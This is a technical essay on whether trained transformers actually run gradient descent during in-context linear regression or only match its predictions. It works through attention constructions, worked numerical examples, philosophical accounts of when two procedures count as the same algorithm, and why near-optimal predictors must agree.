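# Do transformers run gradient descent, or only match its predictions?

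## In-context regression and the claim that transformers run gradient descent

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors (tokens) and updates each of them, layer by layer, using information from the others. Large language models are transformers, and they can do in-context learning, which means answering a new case after being given a few worked examples of the same kind in the input, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a model given two French words with their English translations, followed by a third French word alone, will usually supply the third translation.

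Ordinary machine learning would use such examples to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, so any learning has to happen in the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes while processing the input. One proposal is that these computations carry out gradient descent, the same algorithm engineers use to train networks.

The debate started with three papers on a toy problem, linear regression. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, 2022) trained transformers only on regression problems and found that their errors were close to those of the best textbook method. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, 2023) compared such transformers with several textbook algorithms and proved that a transformer could in principle carry out steps of two of those algorithms. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues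 (*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, 2023) found a much simpler way to build gradient descent into a transformer, with one layer per step, and argued that training leads to this construction.

### The regression task

Each prompt is a list of example pairs followed by a query:

$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_N, y_N, x_{\text{query}})$$

Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and its label $y_i$ is a single number. Each label equals $w \cdot x_i$, where $w$ is a weight vector shared by all the examples and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The model has to output $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ without being given $w$.

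The experimenter draws a fresh $w$ for every prompt, so the network cannot store it in its weights and has to learn it from the examples. In their main experiment, Garg and colleagues set $d$ to 20 and drew both $w$ and the inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Their network had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 new prompts. The penalty was the squared error of its prediction at each point in the prompt, where it predicted the first label from no examples, the second from one example, and so on. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly used a smaller version, with ten dimensions, ten examples and a penalty on the final prediction only.

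The debate is about how a trained transformer, with its weights frozen, estimates $w$ from one prompt in a single pass. Training is a separate process, in which an ordinary optimizer changes the weights over millions of prompts, and nobody disputes that it is a form of gradient descent.

Regression is a convenient setting for this debate because statisticians already know what good answers look like. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that one can then ask precisely which known procedure the trained network emulates.

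### Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent

Stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{OLS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

With no noise and at least $d$ independent examples, this recovers $w$ exactly. With fewer examples, the inverse does not exist and many weight vectors fit perfectly, so the usual convention is to take the shortest one.

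Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, set by a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, which helps when the labels are noisy. If $w$ comes from a Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$ in each direction and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ is the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no other rule has a lower expected squared error on such tasks.

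Gradient descent (GD) has no matrix inverse in it. It starts from some guess for $w$, usually zero, and repeatedly moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For the loss $L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$, one step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each example pushes $w$ along its own $x_i$, in proportion to how wrong the current prediction for that example is. At $w = 0$ every prediction is zero and the error on example $i$ is simply $-y_i$, so the first step and its prediction take an especially plain form:

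$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

This section relies on that last expression, which compares the query with each example input and adds up the labels, each weighted by its comparison.

Suppose $d = 1$, the hidden weight is 3, and there are two examples, $x = 1$ with label 3 and $x = 2$ with label 6. The query is 4, so the right answer is 12. Least squares gives $\hat{w} = (1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 6)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 15/5 = 3$ and predicts 12. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives $15/6 = 2.5$ and predicts 10. One gradient step predicts $\frac{\eta}{2}(3\cdot 4 + 6\cdot 8) = 30\eta$, which is 9.6 for a step size of 0.32, 10 (the ridge answer) for a step size of one third, and 12 (the least-squares answer) for a step size of 0.4.

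In one dimension, some step size always reaches the least-squares answer in one step, but in two dimensions there may be no such step size. Let $w = (2, -1)$, with examples $x_1 = (1, 0)$, label 2, and $x_2 = (1, 1)$, label 1. The query is $(0, 1)$ and the right answer is $-1$. Least squares again finds $w$ exactly. But the one-step prediction is $\frac{\eta}{2}(2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1) = \eta/2$, which has the wrong sign for every positive step size. This happens because the two inputs overlap and the first step ignores the overlap. The inverse $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ in the least-squares formula corrects for it, and further gradient steps do so gradually. With $\eta = 1$, the first three steps predict 0.5, 0 and $-0.125$, and later ones approach $-1$. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ also predicts 0 here, just like two gradient steps, but its weights are $(1, 0)$ while those from gradient descent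 are $(1.25, 0)$, so a query of $(1, 0)$ would distinguish them.

### Self-attention and its linear version

The part of a transformer that moves information between tokens is self-attention. From each token $e_j$ a layer computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_j = W_Q e_j$, a key $k_j = W_K e_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V e_j$. (This "query" is a piece of the machinery and every token has one; the query of the regression task is the last input $x_{\text{query}}$.) To update token $j$, the layer takes the dot product of $q_j$ with every key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds the correspondingly weighted sum of the values to the token, after one more learned matrix $P$:

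$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i \text{softmax}_i(k_i \cdot q_j)\, v_i$$

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, also divides the scores by a constant, but this makes no difference here. A full transformer runs several such "heads" in parallel in each layer and alternates them with small feed-forward networks that process each token separately.

Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

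$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_j)$$

The sum now has the same form as the one-step prediction. In both, each term is a quantity from one example multiplied by the dot product of that example and the query.

The resemblance is older than the debate about in-context learning. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) regrouped the sum as $\left(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\right) q_j$. In this form, the layer builds a temporary weight matrix from the context and applies it to the query. The paper traced the idea to work from the early 1990s in which one network learned to program the quickly changing "fast weights" of another.

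Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the softmax is a real departure from the standard architecture, and they sketch how softmax attention could approximate the linear version. For small scores, the exponential inside the softmax is roughly one plus the score. The "one" adds an unwanted constant to each example's weight, which a second attention head can approximately subtract. Long prompts also help. Under certain assumptions, *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, as the prompt grows without limit, the direction of a single softmax head's output approaches that of one gradient step from zero. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses a similar limit to relate the training of a softmax layer to that of a linear one. These limits guarantee rather little for a prompt of ten or twenty examples.

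### Building one gradient step into one layer

Von Oswald and colleagues put each example into a single token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and give the query a label of zero, so its token is $(x_{\text{query}}, 0)$. Choosing four matrices completes the construction.

- $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the $x$ part of a token and erase the label. The score between example $i$ and the query token is then $x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$.
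- $W_V$ erases the $x$ part and flips the sign of the label, so the value is $(0, -y_i)$.
- $P$ multiplies everything by $\eta/N$.

Put these into the linear attention formula. The $x$ part of the query token stays as it was, and its label slot becomes

$$0 - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

Multiplying the output by $-1$ gives exactly the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights. In the one-dimensional example with $\eta = 0.32$, the scores are 4 and 8 and the values are $-3$ and $-6$. Their products sum to $-60$. Multiplying by $\eta/N = 0.16$ gives $-9.6$, and flipping the sign gives 9.6, as before.

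The initial weights need not be zero. For any other choice $w_0$, the value matrix can produce the error $w_0 \cdot x_i - y_i$ in place of $-y_i$, and the query's label slot starts at $-w_0 \cdot x_{\text{query}}$.

The construction needs $x_i$ and $y_i$ in the same token, whereas Garg and colleagues feed them in as separate tokens, as text would be. Von Oswald and colleagues show that an extra attention layer can combine them, with one head using position information to copy each label into the same token as its input. The construction also puts the factor $\eta/N$ in a fixed weight matrix, although $N$ depends on the prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that nothing explains how a model would arrive at this number. The objection has some force, because a layer built for ten examples but given twenty will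 in effect take a step twice as large, which can be too large if the step size was tuned closely to ten.

The one-step formula can also be described without reference to gradient descent. Garg and colleagues used it, with $\eta = 1$, as a simple baseline, averaging the products $y_i x_i$ and taking the dot product with the query. They did not describe it as gradient descent, and their trained network did far better. In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues note that the same sum is a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts by adding up known labels weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query. They consider that description limited because it covers only a single layer and not how several layers would work together. That seems right, since nothing in the arithmetic of one layer favours "gradient step" over "similarity-weighted sum". The case for calling it gradient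 descent therefore depends on what happens when layers are stacked.

### Updating the labels instead of the weights

Gradient descent as usually written keeps a weight vector in memory and revises it. The constructed transformer has no place for one. It relies on a small piece of algebra instead. Suppose a gradient step changes the weights by $\Delta w$. The new error on example $i$ is

$$(w + \Delta w)\cdot x_i - y_i = w \cdot x_i - (y_i - \Delta w \cdot x_i)$$

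So changing the weights by $\Delta w$ gives the same errors as keeping the weights fixed and subtracting $\Delta w \cdot x_i$ from each label.

The layer updates the example tokens by the same formula as the query token, so each label $y_j$ becomes $y_j - \Delta w \cdot x_j$, the part of the label that the first step has not accounted for. A second layer with identical matrices then takes a gradient step from zero weights on a regression problem whose labels are these residuals. After each layer, the query's label slot holds minus the sum of the predictions so far. $K$ such layers therefore carry out $K$ steps of gradient descent.

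Here is the one-dimensional example again, with $\eta = 0.32$ and the right answer 12:

| After layer | Label of $x=1$ | Label of $x=2$ | Query's label slot | Prediction | Weight that GD would hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −9.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −11.52 | 11.52 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.048 | −11.904 | 11.904 | 2.976 |

Each layer removes four fifths of the remaining error. From the second layer on, the query token's slot holds a provisional prediction instead of zero. If the query token supplied a key and value like the example tokens, that prediction would enter the sum as if it were a label, so the construction takes keys and values only from the example tokens.

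The network does not store the values in the last column of the table, but we can recover them by dividing the prediction by the query, or in higher dimensions by trying several queries. This gives an implicit weight vector, which is the linear rule that the predictions follow, whether or not the network stores it. A search of the activations for a stored copy of $w$ could therefore find nothing even in a network built to run gradient descent.

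### Three strengths of the claim

"Transformers run gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and the arguments for them are of very different kinds.

The weakest reading is that a transformer *can* run gradient descent, meaning that some setting of its weights makes it do so. The construction above proves this for linear attention. Akyürek and colleagues prove a similar result for a more standard transformer, with softmax, feed-forward layers and separate tokens for $x$ and $y$. They build a few primitive operations (copy, multiply, divide, apply a linear map) out of single layers and chain them together. A gradient step on one example then takes a fixed number of layers and a hidden state whose size grows in proportion to $d$.

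But the same paper proves the same kind of result for ridge regression. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates a matrix inverse one example at a time, and a transformer can carry out this update with a hidden state that grows like $d^2$. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, observes that attention multiplies and adds, which suits gradient descent, while least squares requires division. He gets the division from layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a vector by its own spread. His construction puts the variance of the inputs in one entry of the vector and its negative in another, and keeps every other entry tiny, so rescaling amounts to dividing by that variance. Two layers are enough to fit a straight line by exact least squares. *From Approximation to Emergence* informally states a theorem that transformers can approximate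 any continuous rule from a prompt to a prediction, including nearest-neighbour rules. So the weakest reading is true, but it does very little to distinguish gradient descent from other methods.

A stronger reading is that training *produces* a transformer that runs gradient descent, at least when the training data consist of regression prompts. Akyürek and colleagues say their theorems show what a transformer can implement "though not necessarily learn". *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) explains that an algorithm needs a specific configuration of weights, and it is not obvious that training will find it, since training is not guaranteed to find the best weights. (Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies each step by a fixed matrix that rescales directions.) Von Oswald and colleagues do make the stronger claim for small attention-only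 networks, and describe those networks as mesa-optimizers, models that carry out an optimization of their own. In November 2026 Hagiwara still considered it unclear whether training produces the gradient-descent constructions in the literature.

The strongest version of the claim is that language models, which are trained on text rather than regression problems, also learn in context by gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and add that gradient descent may be only one of several mechanisms. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, go further and explain in-context learning in GPT models as "implicit finetuning". They start from the regrouping that Schlag and colleagues used. Without the softmax, the examples in a prompt add a matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ to the one the attention layer would otherwise apply to the query, and a gradient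 step on a linear layer also adds a sum of such products to its weights. In the regression construction, however, the values are the errors of a specific loss because the weight matrices were chosen to make them so. For GPT, Dai and colleagues treat the values as gradients by analogy, and the algebra alone does not give a loss whose gradients they would be.

Shen and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that some weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent from the hypothesis that this holds for any weights that pretraining yields, on any well-defined task. They place networks trained only on regression prompts under the first hypothesis. Such a network is trained only on pairs followed by a query, and it is tested on the same narrow family of tasks. A language model acquires in-context learning from text that isn't deliberately arranged this way, so even with a complete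 account of the regression networks, the claim about language models would need separate evidence.

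## When two procedures count as the same algorithm

We need some idea of when two procedures are the same algorithm before we can say that a network runs gradient descent rather than only matching its predictions. Cognitive scientists faced this problem decades ago when they studied how people do arithmetic or search their memories, because a computer program could give the same answers as a person while working in a different way.

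In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), the vision researcher David Marr distinguished four levels of description: the computation itself, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms that the algorithm uses, and the hardware. (His later and better-known scheme has three levels.) His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. A digital computer does this with a serial algorithm, while a laser and photographic plates do it in parallel, so different algorithms can carry out the same computation.

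In the regression task, the computation is to predict the query's label with the lowest expected error. Inverting a matrix and running gradient descent are candidate algorithms for doing this. A low error is therefore direct evidence about the computation but only indirect evidence about the algorithm. Marr also held that the available mechanisms help determine which algorithm to use. Hagiwara's remark that attention suits gradient descent is similar. This suitability is a reason to guess that a trained network runs gradient descent, but it doesn't show that the network does.

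### A ladder of equivalence

Let $A$ and $B$ be two procedures that take a prompt $p$ and return a prediction, and let $D$ be the distribution from which prompts come. There are at least five ways for them to agree, from the loosest to the strictest:

- Similar error: their mean squared errors against the true labels, averaged over $D$, differ by less than some small $\varepsilon$.
- Similar outputs: $\mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\left[(A(p) - B(p))^2\right] < \varepsilon$.
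- Same function: $A(p) = B(p)$ for every possible prompt, including prompts that $D$ never produces.
- Same steps: they compute the same function, and a one-to-one map $f$ turns the sequence of intermediate states in $A$ into the sequence in $B$, on every prompt.
- Same causal structure: the map also survives tampering. If someone changes a state of $A$ from $s$ to $s'$, and the matching state of $B$ from $f(s)$ to $f(s')$, the rest of the two runs still correspond.

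Two procedures are behaviorally equivalent if they produce similar outputs or compute the same function, and mechanistically equivalent if they have the same causal structure. Each relation on the list implies the ones above it, with a suitable choice of $\varepsilon$, but none implies any below it.

Two procedures can have similar errors but different outputs. If the right answer is always 12, a procedure that always predicts 13 and one that always predicts 11 have the same squared error, but their predictions never match.

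Two procedures can give the same outputs on every input tested and still compute different functions. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* gives an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer that follows the rule $(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n$ returns the numbers 1 to 5 unchanged, because the product is zero for each of them. "Return the input" fits those five results perfectly, but for 6 the computer returns 126.

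The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn describes a similar problem in *What is Cognitive Science?*, where he imagines a box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes before a single one, except after one particular pattern, where the order is reversed. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". It would disappear if the box transmitted French. Watching the box in its usual surroundings therefore reveals almost nothing about how it works, and the same is largely true of testing a transformer only on the kind of regression prompts it was trained on.

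Flanagan's computer also shows that two programs can compute the same function by different steps. Suppose its program ends with $+(2n - n)$ instead of $+n$. The outputs are the same for every input, but only the first version computes $2n$ along the way. Cognitive scientists call two programs weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires their intermediate states to correspond one to one, with matching transitions. Buller, who cites Pylyshyn for the distinction, points out that any function that one algorithm can compute can be computed by indefinitely many others, so evidence for choosing among them has to concern what happens between input and output.

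Buller thinks we can't identify a system's algorithm by choosing the simplest candidate, and cites a 1966 memory experiment by Sternberg. People saw a short list of digits and then had to say whether a given digit had been on it. They took longer for longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that they scanned the whole list even after finding it. If people search this wastefully, economy is a poor guide to what a system does. Sternberg could use response times as evidence, but a standard transformer runs the same layers for every query, so the equivalent evidence has to come from its activations.

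The last distinction is between producing the same steps and having the same causal structure. Take the earlier one-dimensional example, with inputs 1 and 2, labels 3 and 6, a query of 4 and a step size of 0.32. Gradient descent predicts 9.6, then 11.52, then 11.904. Another program could produce the same sequence by computing the prediction after step $k$ directly as $12(1 - 0.2^k)$, where 12 is the least-squares answer. (A similar formula exists for any one-dimensional prompt.) Now suppose someone changes the first prediction from 9.6 to 5. In gradient descent, this means changing the weight from 2.4 to 1.25, and the next step corrects most of the error and gives 10.6. The other program still gives 11.52, because it doesn't use its previous prediction.

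In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use an account of causation that fits this case. One variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. On this account, the first prediction helps cause the second in gradient descent, but not in the other program. If we read strong equivalence as a condition on ordinary runs, it would not distinguish the two programs.

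### Why no single relation settles the matter

The logician Richard Shore once asked for a definition of "the same algorithm", as one of three problems he considered probably "pie-in-the-sky". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise equivalence relation on programs can capture the intuitive idea, which would rule out each of the relations above as the correct definition.

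Part of their case is that competent people disagree about when two algorithms are the same. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual version divides and keeps the remainder, so for 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the answer is 6. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, which takes more steps. Another version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. For 48 and 18 it goes straight to 6, because the nearest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54. On some inputs this version shares no intermediate state with the usual one, yet all three are called Euclid's algorithm. So the "same steps" relation is stricter than what mathematicians ordinarily mean by "same algorithm".

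Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm also depends on the level of description. On a simple machine that writes numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions become the same program.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer working with limited computer memory may need to distinguish two programs that a mathematician would treat as one idea. Gurevich and Huggins (1998) had already expressed this view in their title, *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

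Equivalence must be transitive, so if $A$ is equivalent to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, then $A$ is equivalent to $C$. This causes a problem even for one person with one purpose. Blass and colleagues consider a teacher who sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort, a different algorithm by anyone's standards, if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort.

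Regression has a chain of this kind as well. Multiply each gradient step by the matrix

$$M_t = (1-t)\,I + t\,(X^\top X/N)^{-1}$$

At $t = 0$ this is ordinary gradient descent. At $t = 1$, with a step size of one, a single step from zero reaches the least-squares solution exactly, if the inverse exists. No obvious value of $t$ separates gradient descent from matrix inversion.

None of this makes the ladder useless. Each relation on it is well defined once we have fixed which states to compare, and they support different conclusions. What the argument rules out is asking whether a transformer "really" runs gradient descent without saying at what level of detail, or for what purpose. (A warning about terms: Blass and colleagues use "behavioral equivalence" for programs with the same states, initial states and transitions, which is far stricter than the usual meaning.)

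### A definition for neural networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, adapt the question to networks. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a network, written in a fixed set of variables. Its implementations are all the network settings it faithfully describes, under some permitted way of matching internal states to its variables. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. They are approximately equivalent if every implementation of one lies within a small distance of some implementation of the other, where distance depends on the internal states the task's inputs produce.

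They also offer a test that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It uses two networks and a variant of the first that runs the same algorithm, made, for instance, by altering parts that play no role in the task. The test compares the first network's internal states with those of its variant and those of the second network to see which are closer. Closeness is measured by how well a linear map turns one set of states into the other. This comparison is repeated with many variants, in both directions. The score is 1 if the variants are closer only half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

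Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 variant networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. This is encouraging, but Sun and Toneva knew the algorithms in advance and built the variants to preserve them.

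The most useful result for the gradient-descent debate may be a negative one in their appendix. If we can choose the variables freely, any two networks that compute the same function on a task count as equivalent. This is trivially true because we can describe both using only an input and an output. It also follows because a third network could run both computations side by side and average their answers, and each original computation would then be a faithful description of that network. A network could run gradient descent alongside a matrix inversion this way. So a claim about the algorithm has no content beyond the input–output function until we specify the variables and the permitted ways of matching them to the network.

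### Matrix inversion and gradient descent run to convergence

Gradient descent, started from zero with a small enough step size, converges to the least-squares solution, or to the one with the smallest norm if there are many. In the limit, it computes the same function as the matrix formula. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and no fixed number of steps is enough to reach that solution for every prompt.

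In the earlier two-dimensional example, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and a step size of one, gradient descent takes 24 steps to come within 0.01 of the right answer. If the second input is instead $(1, 0.1)$, with its label changed to match, it takes nearly 1,900. The two inputs now point in almost the same direction, so the examples give little information about the perpendicular direction, and the error in that direction shrinks very slowly. On a prompt like this, the outputs alone are enough to tell the two procedures apart.

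It is less clear that their steps must differ, because "inverting a matrix" names a result and not a method. Written out in full, the weights after $K$ gradient steps from zero are

$$w_K = \left[\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\left(I - \frac{\eta}{N}X^\top X\right)^j\right] X^\top y$$

and as $K$ grows, the matrix in square brackets approaches $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. A program that adds up this matrix first and then multiplies it by $X^\top y$ is inverting a matrix approximately. A program that works through the steps one at a time is running gradient descent. For any given $K$ they compute the same function, much like Euclid's algorithm with division and with subtraction.

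Their intermediate states still differ. The first program builds up a $d \times d$ matrix that depends only on the inputs $x_i$, whereas the weights in gradient descent depend, from the first step onward, on the labels too. We could tell the two apart by changing the labels and checking which internal states change. It seems right to call them different algorithms, at least if we care about what the network computes along the way.

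### Stored weights and updated labels

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues never stores a weight vector and subtracts from the labels instead. Is it still gradient descent?

In an ordinary run, the steps correspond exactly. Given the prompt, each weight vector $w$ determines the remaining labels $y_i - w \cdot x_i$ and the query's label slot $-w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. The remaining labels in turn determine $w$ if gradient descent starts from zero, because its weights are then always a linear combination of the example inputs.

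Gradient descent and the transformer can respond differently when we change a value partway through. In the one-dimensional example, the prediction after one step is 9.6 and the remaining labels are 0.6 and 1.2. As before, if we change the stored weight so that the prediction becomes 5, the next step brings it to 10.6. If we instead change only the query's label slot in the transformer to $-5$, the prediction is also 5, but the next layer adds the same 1.92 as it would have without the change. The prediction becomes 6.92 and eventually settles at 7.4 instead of 12, because the example labels don't reflect the change and later layers can't correct it. To match the effect of changing the weight, we also have to change the remaining labels to 1.75 and 3.5, which makes the next prediction 10.6 again.

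So the two have the same causal structure if we allow only changes that correspond to some weight vector, but not if we allow any slot to change alone. Blass and colleagues discuss a comparable pair of programs, one that stores an intermediate result and one that recomputes each piece when needed. They conclude that the difference matters when time and memory are tight and is otherwise an implementation detail. It seems reasonable to call both versions gradient descent here too, so an experimenter who alters a single slot and sees no correction has not ruled out gradient descent.

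### One gradient step and a weighted sum of labels

The one-step prediction $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$ can be described as either a gradient step from zero or a similarity-weighted sum. Even the strictest equivalence relation considered here can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both involve the same products, in the same order, with the same causal relations.

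Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that redescribing what a language model does as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication can settle questions about its mechanisms. They are criticizing people who dismiss language models this way, but flattering redescriptions have the same problem, since calling a weighted sum "gradient descent" doesn't reveal any further mechanism.

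How the system behaves beyond one step from zero could make the name "gradient descent" informative. If we repeat the step in the one-dimensional example, gradient descent uses the remaining errors and moves the prediction from 9.6 to 11.52, while adding the same weighted sum of the original labels again gives 19.2. If the starting weight is already 3, the correct value, a gradient step leaves the prediction at 12, but adding the weighted sum gives 21.6. The procedures differ because a gradient step on squared error depends on how wrong the current prediction is, and vanishes when there is no error left.

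Even then, calling a procedure "gradient descent" requires specifying the loss. Adding the same weighted sum at every step is gradient descent on another loss, $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$, whose gradient is the same for every $w$. A single step from zero does not distinguish this loss from squared error. A one-layer network has no second step to examine and may have no adjustable starting point, so "gradient descent" is a correct but optional description of it. In a deeper network, we can check whether later layers compute their updates from the remaining errors.

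### The deflationary view

One could reply that this standard is too strict, and that "the transformer implements gradient descent" just means that the transformer's predictions approximately match those of gradient descent. Buller reports that Flanagan took a similar view of his computer, and thought we should probably accept every functionally equivalent description that fits the evidence as a genuine explanation. This view has some merit. Ordinary computers also run gradient descent only approximately, because they round numbers. And if sameness depends on purpose, similar outputs are enough for someone who only wants to forecast a network's error on familiar prompts.

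Buller objects that the $+n$ and $+(2n-n)$ programs are incompatible hypotheses about the computer's intermediate states, so at most one can be true. He compares accepting both to accepting both Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy on the grounds that each can account for the planets' apparent backward motion.

For transformers, the deflationary view awkwardly implies that one network can implement several algorithms at once. In the one-dimensional example, a network that predicts 10 agrees with both ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ and one gradient step of size one third. Someone can still use "implements" this way, but they then have no grounds for expecting the network to improve its prediction layer by layer, correct an altered intermediate state, or follow gradient descent on prompts unlike the ones they tested.

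## Why different procedures give nearly the same predictions

If a trained transformer and a textbook algorithm are both about as accurate as any predictor can be on a certain kind of prompt, their predictions on those prompts must be nearly the same, regardless of how each one computes them.

### Squared error and the best possible predictor

Take a single prompt, with its examples and its query fixed. Many weight vectors could have produced it, so the query's label $y$ has a range of possible values. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the examples alone never settle which value is right, and that the distribution of tasks has to do the rest. Let $m$ be the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability. If a predictor outputs $f$, its expected squared error on this prompt is

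$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-y)^2\right] = (f-m)^2 + \mathbb{E}\left[(m-y)^2\right]$$

The cross term vanishes because $y$ equals $m$ on average. The last term doesn't depend on $f$, so the best output is $m$. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) derives the Bayes-optimal predictor in much the same way.

A predictor's excess error is its mean squared error minus the lowest possible mean squared error. Averaging the equation over prompts shows that the excess error equals the mean squared distance between the predictor's outputs and $m$. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network's outputs towards $m$, and any two computations that produce the same outputs have the same loss.

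With Gaussian weights and noise, $m$ is the ridge prediction with the $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ given earlier, and Bayes' rule explains why. The probability density of $w$ given the examples is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right]\right)$$

The square brackets contain exactly what ridge regression minimises. The density is Gaussian, so its mean lies at its peak, which is the ridge solution. As the noise shrinks to zero, this solution becomes ordinary least squares or, if there are too few examples to determine a unique solution, the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Akyürek and colleagues point out that comparing a transformer with least squares on noiseless data therefore also compares it with the Bayes-optimal predictor.

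Other training tasks give a different $m$. If a network trains on only $M$ fixed weight vectors, $m$ is their average, weighted towards those that fit the examples better. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses this predictor as its standard for memorising the training tasks, and ridge regression as its standard for generalising beyond them. The two predictors converge as $M$ grows, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that ridge regression is approximately optimal once $M$ is large. In *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), Bai, Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on a mixture of two noise levels, for which no single $\lambda$ is optimal. Its error came close to that of the optimal ridge predictor at each level, and it beat ridge regression with any fixed $\lambda$. So if a transformer behaves like ridge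 regression, that mainly reflects its training tasks.

### How far apart two good predictors can be

Root-mean-square differences obey the triangle inequality, just as distances do. If predictors $A$ and $B$ have excess errors $a$ and $b$, then $A$ is $\sqrt{a}$ away from $m$ and $B$ is $\sqrt{b}$ away, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(A-B)^2\right] \le \left(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}\right)^2$$

With $a = b = 0.01$, the bound is 0.04. The predictors reach it if $A$ is always 0.1 above $m$ and $B$ is always 0.1 below. If their deviations from $m$ are uncorrelated, the mean squared difference is $a + b = 0.02$. *Representation Curriculum* (2026), a paper on ranking systems, uses the same inequality to show that two predictors with unequal excess errors must have a mean squared difference of at least $(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b})^2$.

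Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, get a similar bound by comparing $A$ and $B$ with their average. They use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(A-B)^2\right] = 2\left(\text{MSE}_A + \text{MSE}_B - 2\,\text{MSE}_{\text{average}}\right)$$

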